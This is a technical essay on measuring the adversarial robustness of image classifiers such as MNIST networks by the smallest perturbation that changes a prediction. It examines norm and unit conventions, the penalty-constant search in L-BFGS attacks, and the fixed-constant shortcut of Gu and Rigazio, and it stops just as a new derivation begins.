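# Measuring adversarial robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, and comparing architectures with one fixed penalty constant

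## The distance to the nearest misclassified image, and how it is written as a number

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which that label stays the same under small pixel changes chosen to alter it. One way to measure robustness is by distance, meaning the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier give a different label, averaged over many pictures. A larger average means a more robust classifier.

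The subject in its present form began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which took networks that performed well and found, for every image tried, a barely visible change that made the network give a wrong label. It called the altered images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces deliberate attacks on classifiers back to work from 2004 on getting spam past linear filters, where an attacker could rewrite as much of the message as necessary. The 2013 result was surprising because such small changes were enough. A year later, *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) used the average size of the change as a score for comparing network architectures, or arrangements of layers.

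### From pixels to a label

Both papers took most of their measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels. The usual loading step, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes, rescales every pixel value from 0–255 to 0–1.

A neural network passes the 784 numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces ten numbers called logits, one per digit, and the predicted label is the digit with the largest logit. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, describes the two functions usually applied next. Softmax turns the logits z₁,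 …, z₁₀ into positive numbers that add up to one, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which people read as probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct digit, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack, meaning an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

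Each image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, which the classifier divides into ten regions, one per label. The regions meet at the decision boundary, where two logits tie for first place. An adversarial example is a point just across the boundary from an image that the classifier labels correctly. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as turning a 3 into an 8. The targeted distance is never shorter than the untargeted one, since the nearest wrong region may belong to some other digit. Targeting can still help find the untargeted distance. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the target to steer the search and accept any misclassification it produces.

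### The size of a change

The change r is a list of 784 numbers, one to add to each pixel. A norm reduces this list to one non-negative number, and robustness research uses four norms. L0 counts the pixels that change. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L2 is the Euclidean length, √(r₁² + … + r₇₈₄²). L∞ is the largest absolute change to any pixel.

The four norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Raising one pixel by 0.8 gives an L0 of 1 and a value of 0.8 in each of the other three norms. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.05 gives an L0 of 784, an L1 of 39.2, an L2 of 1.4 and an L∞ of 0.05. The second change is one-sixteenth the size of the first by L∞, but nearly twice as large by L2.

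There is no settled answer to which norm is right, because it depends on which changes leave the content of the picture alone. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) presents the pixel-precision argument for L∞, that a change below 1/255, one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, should not alter what the picture shows. The paper uses L2 for its own analysis but acknowledges that L∞ seems better for nearly black-and-white images such as MNIST digits, since even an L∞ change of about 0.1 cannot turn one digit into another.

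The choice of norm can also change which network ranks as more robust. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports average distances for an ordinary MNIST network and for one trained with adversarial examples of limited L∞ size. The distances for the ordinary network are 0.066 in L∞, 1.00 in L2 and 6.04 in L1, and those for the adversarially trained network are 0.326, 1.12 and 3.36. The training increased the L∞ distance about fivefold and the L2 distance slightly, but reduced the L1 distance. Szegedy and colleagues and Gu and Rigazio both used L2, and distances from here on are in L2 unless the text gives another norm.

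### The minimal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier k at an image x as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

The r that achieves the minimum is the minimal perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues use the targeted version, in which k(x + r) must equal a chosen label. They also require every pixel of x + r to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. An attack finds a successful perturbation that may not be the smallest, and the size of that perturbation is the distortion for that image. Average distortion is the mean of these sizes over a set of images.

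The average distance depends on which label the new prediction is compared with. Scionis and colleagues use the true label, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the classifier's original prediction, so the same image has a positive distance. The difference hardly matters for a network that errs on one or two per cent of images, but it does matter for one that errs on twenty per cent.

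Much current evaluation instead fixes a size ε in advance and reports robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified under every change of at most that size. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, does this. An image counts towards robust accuracy at ε exactly when its minimal distance (by the true-label rule) exceeds ε. If three images lie at distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 4, the average distance is 2, while robust accuracy is two thirds at ε = 1 and one third at ε = 2. Robust accuracy at every size can be calculated from the distances and plotted as a curve, but its value at a single size is not enough to recover them.

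### The linear case, and why deep networks have no formula

For one kind of classifier nobody has to search. A linear classifier with two labels computes a single number, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. It gives one label when f(x) is positive and the other when f(x) is negative, so the decision boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0. To reach that surface, a change r has to cancel f(x), which means w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·r can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖r‖ in size. Therefore ‖r‖ is at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖, and a change that points straight along w attains this bound. The result is

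distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, with r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

This r moves the image exactly onto the boundary, not past it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who build their attack on the formula, lengthen the final change by 2 per cent to cross the boundary.

For a two-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.8), with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, we get f(x) = 3 and ‖w‖ = 5. The distance to the boundary is therefore 3/5 = 0.6, and the nearest point on it is (0.24, 0.32). For other norms, only the denominator changes. The L∞ distance divides by the sum of the absolute weights, which gives 3/7 ≈ 0.43, and both pixels change by the same amount. The L1 distance divides by the largest absolute weight, which gives 3/4 = 0.75, and only the second pixel changes.

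Multiplying w and b by ten makes the score f(x) ten times larger but leaves the distance to the boundary at 0.6. A high score or a confident softmax output is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the boundary is far away.

With more than two labels, a linear classifier has one such distance for each rival label, equal to the gap between the predicted label's logit and the rival's, divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these is the distance to the nearest misclassified image. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats the logit gap as a distance to cover and the denominator as the speed of travel. The runner-up label need not be the nearest, because a rival with a gap of 3 and a speed of 3 is reached sooner than one with a gap of 2 and a speed of 1.

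In a deep network the speed changes along the way, because each ReLU that switches on or off alters the effective weights. The boundary is therefore made of many flat pieces, and the formula holds on only one piece at a time. The number of possible on–off patterns doubles with every neuron. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, cite earlier proofs that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no efficient algorithm solves it in every case unless P = NP. They also prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true L1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For ten thousand neurons ln n is roughly 9, so even a very loose guarantee is out of reach in general. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier. Exact methods were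 also slow in practice. Weng and colleagues mention a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons for which checking a single data point could take a few hours.

The remaining option is to use an attack. Szegedy and colleagues devised one that minimises a weighted sum of distance and loss, and Gu and Rigazio used it with a small modification. Any successful change proves that the minimal distance is no larger than the size of that change, but not how much smaller it might be. In the L1 comparison above, another attack, EAD, gave a distance of 6.38 for the ordinary MNIST network and 8.26 for the specially trained one. Someone using only EAD would have concluded that the training had helped in L1, but a better search reduced the second network's figure to 3.36.

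### One change, four numbers

Even when two groups agree on the norm and the attack, they may print different numbers for the same change. Four forms are common:

- the L2 norm, √(Σ rᵢ²);
- the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ rᵢ² / n), where n is the number of pixel values;
- the mean squared change, Σ rᵢ² / n;
- the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the image, ‖r‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

For MNIST, n = 784 and √784 = 28, so the L2 norm is 28 times the root-mean-square value. The mean squared change is the square of the root-mean-square value. The relative form also requires the norm of the image, which we can estimate from pixel statistics. *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. The average squared pixel is therefore 0.1307² + 0.3081² ≈ 0.112, and a typical digit has an L2 norm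 of √(784 × 0.112) ≈ 9.4. This is also the digit's L2 distance from an all-black image, so it is a useful reference for judging the size of a perturbation.

A root-mean-square change of 0.084 corresponds to a mean squared change of 0.0071 and an L2 norm of 2.35, which is about 25 per cent of the norm of a typical digit. Image compression engineers would express this change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 21.5 decibels. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) derives that conversion and notes that the ratio depends only on the L2 norm of the change.

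Average L2 and root-mean-square distances convert exactly, because one is always 28 times the other. Converting a dataset average into either of the other two forms is only approximate, because the average of the squared changes is larger than the square of the average change whenever the size of the change varies between images, and an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages. Preprocessing also affects the reported distance. Many MNIST pipelines subtract 0.1307 from each pixel and divide by 0.3081, which makes a distance 3.2 times as large as it is in ordinary pixel units.

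Gu and Rigazio define distortion as (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², a mean squared change, and report averages between 0.084 and 0.098 for four ordinary MNIST networks. A mean squared change of 0.084 is an L2 norm of 28 × √0.084 ≈ 8.1, close to the 9.4 that would erase a whole digit, yet they call adversarial noise tiny. If 0.084 is instead a root-mean-square value, the L2 norm is 2.35, which is at least plausible.

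Two further facts support the second reading. Gu and Rigazio say they follow the procedure of Szegedy and colleagues, whose formula includes the square root. Bell, who states the root-mean-square definition explicitly, later measured 0.086 and 0.087 on networks with the same layer sizes as the two for which Gu and Rigazio report 0.084 and 0.087. Most likely, the square root was left out of the printed formula by mistake. This is a fairly safe inference from the size of the numbers, so the 2014 figures are given below as root-mean-square values.

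Szegedy and colleagues make a similar mistake. In one experiment they enlarge their adversarial changes from a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 to 0.1, but their printed formula divides by the L2 norm and multiplies by 0.1. On an MNIST image that would give an L2 norm of 0.1, or a root-mean-square size of 0.0036, so the formula would shrink the changes.

### The first table of distances

Szegedy and colleagues published the first average distortions for neural networks, covering six MNIST models. For each model, they report the average root-mean-square change that reduced accuracy on the training set to 0 per cent. Three of the models are linear softmax classifiers that differ in weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on large weights during training. Two are networks with two hidden layers, and their names give the layer sizes. The last is a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder,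 a layer trained to reproduce its input. Bell repeated the measurement for five of the six models, with 300 adversarial examples for each.

| Model | Test error, 2013 | Root-mean-square distortion, 2013 | Same as L2 norm | Root-mean-square distortion, Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 | 0.123 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 | 0.178 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 | 0.278 |
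| FC100-100-10 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 | 0.086 |
| FC200-200-10 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 | 0.087 |
| AE400-10 (autoencoder) | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 | – |

The root-mean-square unit makes adversarial changes easy to compare with random noise, because Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 has a root-mean-square size of about 0.1. When Szegedy and colleagues added such noise to the training images, every model's error rate stayed within about three percentage points of its rate on clean images. FC100-100-10 made no errors on the noisy images, but adversarial changes little more than half as large made it wrong every time. The errors therefore depend almost entirely on the direction of the change, as one would expect from the linear formula.

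The largest distance in the table, 0.14, belongs to the worst classifier, a linear model with extreme weight decay that misclassifies one test image in five. Szegedy and colleagues included it to see whether adversarial examples would still occur in such a setting. By average distortion alone it would be the most robust of the six, so a distance score is close to meaningless without an error rate beside it. Smaller weights alone don't explain the large distance, because shrinking w and b by the same factor leaves the distance unchanged. The penalty must also have changed the direction of the weights, or the balance between the weights and the constant term, and this greatly reduced accuracy.

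The smaller differences between models may not be reliable. Bell's distances are 1.3 to 2 times as large as the originals. Exact agreement was unlikely because the regularisation differed and Bell typically stopped training after 21 passes through the data, whereas Szegedy and colleagues trained to convergence. In both sets of results, linear models with more weight decay have larger distances, and the two networks with two hidden layers have relatively small ones. But the linear model with the weakest penalty falls between those two networks in the 2013 results and well above both in Bell's rerun.

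Szegedy and colleagues also give a rough idea of the noise. They split the training set in two, trained the 100-100-10 design once on each half, and measured distortion on the test set. The distortion was 0.062 for one copy and 0.058 for the other. Changing only the training data therefore produced a gap of 0.004, which is more than half the gap between FC100-100-10 and FC200-200-10 in the main table.

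AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network that sorts colour photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes, had an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images. This is about a ninth of the 0.058 for FC100-100-10, mostly because distortion is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values in the image, and not because AlexNet is more fragile. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) computes L2 distances for ImageNet over 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Multiplying AlexNet's distortion by the square root of that number, about 388, gives an L2 norm of 2.5, which is larger than the 1.6 of FC100-100-10. If the original average divided by the number of pixels instead of the number of colour values, AlexNet's L2 norm would be about 1.5, nearly the same as that of FC100-100-10.

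Bell divides by √n to allow comparison between problems with different numbers of pixels. This works for the same picture at two resolutions, because if each pixel is replaced by four copies of itself, the L2 norm of any visible change doubles while the root-mean-square value stays the same. The argument doesn't extend to comparing digits with photographs, and the relative form gives yet another answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found average changes of 11 and 20 per cent of the image norm for two MNIST networks, and 0.19 and 0.27 per cent for two ImageNet networks, a ratio between about 40 and 105. All of these conversions are arithmetically correct, but depending on which is used, the photograph classifiers appear either slightly more robust than the digit classifiers or a hundred times less robust.

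The two experiments also differed in ways that no conversion can correct. The MNIST averages cover a whole training set, while the AlexNet average covers 64 photographs. The AlexNet examples that Szegedy and colleagues display were also all misclassified as "ostrich". Requiring one particular wrong label, rather than accepting any, can lengthen the distance but cannot shorten it.

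## Finding the smallest perturbation for one image by searching for the penalty constant

For an image x and a wrong label l, the targeted problem of Szegedy and colleagues is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The pixel limits are easy to enforce, because a program can clip any value that leaves the range. The label condition is harder. At almost every point, a small step leaves the label unchanged, so the label alone doesn't show which direction would help. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) points out that a limit on the size of r would be much easier to enforce. A program can shrink a change that is too long, but it has no comparably simple way to move a failed change to the nearest successful one.

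*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) shows that the untargeted version of the problem is difficult even for a linear classifier. The images to which such a classifier gives one label form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The misclassified images lie outside the correct label's region, and a line between two of them can pass through that region. An algorithm that only moves downhill may therefore leave the region on one side when there is a shorter way out on the other. Fixing the wrong label in advance removes this difficulty for linear classifiers, but finding the untargeted distance then requires trying every wrong label. Tabacof and Valle thought this would take too much computation for ImageNet, so they picked target labels at random.

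### The penalty objective

Szegedy and colleagues replace the label condition with the cross-entropy loss for the target label, which changes smoothly as the pixels change. The new problem is

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the network gives l a higher probability. The penalty constant c multiplies the distance, so it sets how much the loss must fall to justify a greater distance. With c = 2, increasing the distance by 0.1 is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.2.

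Szegedy and colleagues minimise this sum with box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) is a general-purpose minimiser that estimates how a function curves from the last few gradients and uses that estimate to choose the direction and length of its next step. The box-constrained version also keeps every variable, here every pixel, within fixed limits.

The two-pixel image from the linear case above shows what c does. Its score is 3, the length of w is 5, and the distance to the boundary is 0.6. A move of length t straight towards the boundary changes the score to 3 − 5t. If the score is the gap between the two logits, the cross-entropy loss for the other label is then ln(1 + e^(3−5t)). The sum ct + ln(1 + e^(3−5t)) is smallest where the loss falls at the rate c, which gives t = (3 − ln(c/(5 − c)))/5 as long as the pixels stay in range. Dividing the sum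 by c doesn't move its minimum, so a weight of c on the distance is equivalent to a weight of 1/c on the loss.

| Weight on the distance, c | Equivalent weight on the loss, 1/c | Length of the change | New label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.52 | no |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.62 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 (both pixels black) | yes |

The attack succeeds only when c is below 2.5, the critical constant for this image. Just below 2.5, the change is barely longer than the true minimum of 0.6. At smaller values of c, the change overshoots this minimum because cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed. At c = 0.1, only the pixel limits stop the change from growing.

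The same pattern holds for any loss, provided that the minimiser finds the best solution each time. Let r₁ be the best change for a weight c₁ on the distance, and r₂ the best change for a larger weight c₂. Then

c₁‖r₁‖ + loss₁ ≤ c₁‖r₂‖ + loss₂ and c₂‖r₂‖ + loss₂ ≤ c₂‖r₁‖ + loss₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses gives (c₂ − c₁)(‖r₂‖ − ‖r₁‖) ≤ 0, so raising the distance weight from c₁ to c₂ cannot make the best perturbation longer.

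### Why the method is exact only for convex losses

According to Szegedy and colleagues, the method would find the exact minimal perturbation if the loss were convex, but it only approximates it for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. A convex function has a single valley, so a method that moves downhill until it stops will end at the lowest point. With a convex loss, lowering c also moves the solution continuously away from the original image, and the search can stop where the solution crosses the decision boundary.

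With a non-convex loss, L-BFGS may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Even a perfect minimiser may miss the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whatever the weight c on the distance. Suppose that only three options are available: no change, with a loss of 5; a change of size 1.5 that just crosses the boundary, with a loss of 0.69; and a change of size 1.6, with a loss of 0.01. The minimiser selects no change when c is above about 3.1 and the change of size 1.6 when c is below that, so no value of c yields the change of size 1.5, which is the smallest successful one.

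The claim about convex losses may not hold exactly with ten labels, even for a linear classifier. In the two-pixel example, the loss is ln 2 everywhere on the boundary, so the shortest change that lowers the loss to ln 2 is also the shortest that reaches the boundary. With ten labels, the cross-entropy for the target varies along the edge of the target's region, from ln 2 ≈ 0.69 where one other label ties with the target to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 where all nine do. The path can then cross the edge at a point that is not quite the nearest.

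### Largest or smallest constant

In the table above, the closest adversarial example comes from the largest successful weight on the distance, or equivalently the smallest successful weight on the loss. Szegedy and colleagues put c on the distance but describe searching for the "minimum c>0" that produces the target label. Taken literally, this search would push c towards zero, where the distance no longer counts, because if one value of c succeeds, smaller values generally succeed too, with larger perturbations.

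Other papers make the same mistake. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) also multiply the distance by the constant and have the search try larger and larger values until the attack succeeds, although each increase makes success harder. Rony and colleagues (2018) give one objective that multiplies the distance by the constant and another that multiplies the loss by it, and ask for a "sufficiently high" constant in both cases.

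The error likely comes from the standard recipe for penalty methods, which *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) summarises. The recipe puts a weight on the term that measures how badly a solution violates the condition, and raises that weight until the solution satisfies the condition. For adversarial examples, that term is the loss. The recipe is correct when the weight is on the loss, but several papers use its wording with a formula that puts the weight on the distance. The mistake is probably in the description rather than the experiments, since anyone who ran the search backwards would see large perturbations that did not shrink.

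Tabacof and Valle avoid the problem because they put their constant on the loss. They note that zero always fails and that lower values give smaller distortions, so they look for the lowest value that still works. Carlini and Wagner (2016) also put the constant on the loss in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Below, C is a weight on the loss and c is a weight on the distance.

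### Doubling, then bisection

Tabacof and Valle's search for C, the weight on the loss, has two stages and runs separately for each image:

1. Set C to a small positive number ε.
2. Double C and run box-constrained L-BFGS. Repeat until the network gives the target label.
3. Set the lower limit to zero, where the attack always fails, and the upper limit to the value that has just succeeded.
4. Run L-BFGS with C halfway between the limits. If it succeeds, keep the new change and lower the upper limit to this C. If it fails, raise the lower limit to this C.
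5. Repeat step 4 until the limits are less than ε apart, and return the last successful change.

Each run starts from the perturbation the previous run found instead of from the unaltered image. This warm start saves iterations because neighbouring values of C usually have similar solutions.

Each run may take up to 150 iterations. If ε is 0.001 and the doubling stage first succeeds at about 1, each stage needs roughly ten runs, so one image needs about 20 runs and at most 3,000 iterations. The first bisection step normally tries half of the first successful value of C, which already failed in the doubling stage. With a non-convex loss, repeating this value may still help, because the new run starts from a successful perturbation and could end in a different local minimum.

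Bisection relies on a single threshold, with the attack failing at every C below it and succeeding at every C above it. An imperfect minimiser can break this pattern, for example by succeeding at C = 0.5 but failing at 0.6. The smallest successful C may then not give the smallest successful perturbation the search has found, so it is safer to store the smallest one from any run. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in *AttackBench* and found that many return only their last result, so the benchmark itself keeps the best one.

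The stopping rule also works better for some images than for others. A fixed gap of 0.001 is very precise when the critical constant is 10 but crude when it is 0.002. Rony and colleagues (2018) ran a nine-step search on a set of MNIST images and found that the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values.

### How much the choice of constant matters

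Carlini and Wagner replaced the cross-entropy loss with the gap between the largest logit among the other classes and the target class's logit, and set it to zero once the target's logit was the largest. With this loss, they measured the effect of C by attacking an MNIST network with values from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The attack rarely succeeded when C was below 0.1. It always succeeded when C was above 1, but the adversarial examples were farther from the originals.

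The poorer results when C is above 1 must come from the minimiser, unlike the overshoot in the two-pixel table. For the two-pixel image, the sum with the logit-gap loss is t + C(3 − 5t) up to the boundary and t beyond it. This sum is smallest at t = 0 when C is below 0.2 and at t = 0.6 for every C above 0.2, because moving past the boundary lengthens the change without lowering the loss any further. The same holds for a deep network once C is large enough, at least in ordinary cases, so raising C further should not lengthen the best perturbation. Carlini and Wagner explain that when C is large, the first steps of gradient descent follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the descent then settles on a poor solution.

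They conclude that the best C is usually the smallest one at which the attack succeeds. When they checked this rule against the best C for each attack, it gave a distance within 5 per cent of the best in 70 per cent of cases and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent. These percentages are relative to the same attack at its best C, so they don't show how close the rule comes to the true minimal perturbation.

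A suitable C depends on the scale of the network's logits, so the range from 0.1 to 1 is not a general recommendation. If every logit were ten times larger, a tenth of the former C would have the same effect, and the threshold in the two-pixel example would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. Because the critical constant depends on this scale as well as on the position of the image, it is not by itself a measure of robustness.

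### When the right constant changes during the descent

Carlini and Wagner argue that, for some losses, no single C is suitable throughout a run. They took 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and drew a straight line from each image to an adversarial example of it. The target's logit rose almost linearly along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turns this linear rise into an S-shaped rise in probability, which is nearly flat near the original image and steep near the boundary.

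Suppose the loss depends directly on the target's probability. A first step of length s adds s to the distance and lowers the loss by about s times the size of the gradient, so the sum falls only if C times the gradient's size is greater than 1. Carlini and Wagner give an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore needs a C of about a million to leave the original image. At the adversarial example, a C of 2 would be enough, so a C of a million weights the loss about half a million times more than necessary, and the distance hardly affects the sum. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ with a loss of this kind, the average chosen constant was 10⁶, which matches this estimate.

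They work this out for the target's probability and say that the argument for cross-entropy is similar. That is true for untargeted cross-entropy attacks but not for targeted ones. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss for the correct label. The gradient of that loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and this factor is tiny when the network is confident. Rony and colleagues (2018) describe this difficulty, noting that the cross-entropy starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search. Their attack rescales every gradient to length 1, so the growth no longer matters.

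The 2013 objective instead lowers the loss for the target label, so the corresponding factor is one minus the target's probability. This is close to 1 at the original image and about one half at a boundary between two labels. In the two-pixel example, the slope of the loss falls from 4.76 at the start to 2.5 at the boundary. The argument requires the gradient to be smallest at the original image, but it is largest there, so the argument does not apply to the objective as Szegedy and colleagues printed it. The overshoot in the table and the wide spread of critical constants from image to image are more convincing objections to it.

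### The cost of the search

Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search over C for each image and target label, with up to 10,000 iterations of gradient descent at each step. They used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable. Finding a single distance therefore takes up to 200,000 iterations, and targeting each of the nine wrong labels for 1,000 digits would take up to 1.8 billion.

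Most of the iterations in each search step add little. Carlini and Wagner report in a footnote that Adam came within 5 per cent of its optimum in the first 1,000 iterations in 92 per cent of cases, and that they ran 10,000 for completeness. In 2020, Rony and colleagues found that, with nine search steps, cutting each step from 10,000 iterations to 1,000 left the median distance unchanged, at 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on ImageNet (both averaged over three networks).

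Even with nine steps and early stopping, the search is slow. In their 2018 experiments, Rony and colleagues counted an average of 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST. A batch of 1,000 digits took 14 minutes on one graphics card, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours. Splitting a small budget among several values of C worked poorly. With 100 iterations per digit, four search steps of 25 iterations gave a mean distance of 1.74, compared with 1.40 for the full search. A single run of 100 iterations with one tuned constant gave 1.59 but failed on 0.6 per cent of the digits.

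Newer attacks avoid the repeated runs. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues proposed in 2018, has no penalty constant. It keeps the altered image at a set distance from the original, reducing that distance by 5 per cent whenever the current image is misclassified and increasing it by 5 per cent whenever it isn't. On MNIST, 100 iterations of DDN gave a mean distance of 1.46, slightly worse than the full search over C. On ImageNet, 300 iterations gave 0.37, against 0.47 for the full search, and took about half an hour instead of 35 hours. Their 2020 attack keeps a penalty weight on the loss but adjusts it at every iteration, raising it while the attack is failing and lowering it after a success.

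Cinà and colleagues later limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total. They had to shorten most versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, because the default was 10,000 iterations for each of several values of C. DDN ranked first for L2 distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Carlini and Wagner's attack was not in the top five on either.

None of these alternatives existed in 2014. The simplest way to save computation was to skip the search, and Gu and Rigazio did this by choosing one constant for a whole dataset and network. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a widely used collection of attacks, still suggests skipping the search to speed up Carlini and Wagner's attack.

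## Using one constant for a whole dataset

Gu and Rigazio keep the 2013 objective, c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l), in which c multiplies the distance, but they don't search for a separate c for each image. They choose one value for each pairing of a dataset and a model. Over a large subset of the images, this value should make the sum of the perturbations' L2 norms as small as possible while keeping the network's mean error rate on the altered images above 99 per cent. As a procedure:

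1. Take one trained network and a large subset of the dataset, and give each image a target label.
2. Pick a trial value of c and minimise the objective once for each image in the subset.
3. Add up the L2 norms of the resulting perturbations, and count how many of the altered images the network gets wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other values of c.
5. Discard every value that gives an error rate of 99 per cent or less. From the rest, keep the value with the smallest sum.
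6. Run the attack with this c once on every image in the evaluation, and average the distortions.
7. Start again at step 1 for the next network.

With a perfect minimiser, raising c, the weight on the distance, never lengthens the best perturbation for any image, so the sum in step 3 never increases. The error rate generally falls too. The task in step 5 is therefore to find the largest c that still gives an error rate above 99 per cent, and bisection can do this for the whole subset at once.

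### Why each model needs its own constant

Using one c for several networks would be unfair because the critical constant depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the weights and constant term of the two-pixel classifier by ten leaves its image at distance 0.6 but raises the critical constant, which weights the distance, from 2.5 to 25. With c = 2.4 for both classifiers, the attack finds a distance of 0.62 on the original and 0.66 on the scaled one. With c = 10 for both, it finds 0.63 on the scaled one but never moves the image on the original, so the original looks impossible to fool.

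The size of the logits can differ by more than a factor of ten between real networks. Carlini and Wagner tested defensive distillation, a training method that divides the logits by a constant T during training, so the network learns logits about T times larger. With T = 100, the mean L1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, but on MNIST the average L2 perturbation needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong label rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. A distance weight tuned on the distilled network would probably be too large for the attack to work on the ordinary one.

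Retuning is especially important for the defence that Gu and Rigazio propose. Their Deep Contractive Network is an ordinary network trained with an extra penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes in the layer before it. Its logits should therefore change more slowly as the pixels change. Gu and Rigazio describe c as constant for "a given dataset and model architecture", which could mean that a network and its contractive version shared one value. This seems unlikely, because the contractive versions misclassified all of their adversarial examples. A constant only just small enough to change the original network's predictions would probably have failed to change the contractive network's predictions on many images.

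### What the shortcut saves

Gu and Rigazio explain that a fixed constant makes the procedure simpler and faster, and that they want figures for a whole dataset and model, not for single images. For example, searching over 20 values of c for each of 10,000 images takes 200,000 runs of the minimiser. Trying the 20 values on a tuning subset of 1,000 images takes 20,000 runs, and measuring all 10,000 images with the chosen value takes another 10,000, for a total of 30,000. With at most 150 iterations per run, the limit that Tabacof and Valle later used, the maximum falls from 30 million iterations to 4.5 million.

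The saving grows with the number of images evaluated and shrinks as the tuning subset gets larger, reaching zero if the subset is the whole dataset. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, the same calculation gives 80,000 runs instead of 1.2 million. Gu and Rigazio call their subset "sufficiently large" but do not give its size.

They had good reason to limit computation. They report average distortions for 15 networks, counting each variant separately. They also trained autoencoders to turn adversarial images back into the originals, which required adversarial examples from the training set for each of four networks. If they attacked all 70,000 MNIST images for those four networks, a 20-step search for each image would have taken 5.6 million runs. Using a fixed constant, tuned on 1,000 images per network, would have reduced that to 360,000.

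### The error for a linear classifier

The derivation below extends the two-pixel calculation to a whole set of images, to show when using the same constant for every image distorts the measured distances. It is not taken from any of these papers.

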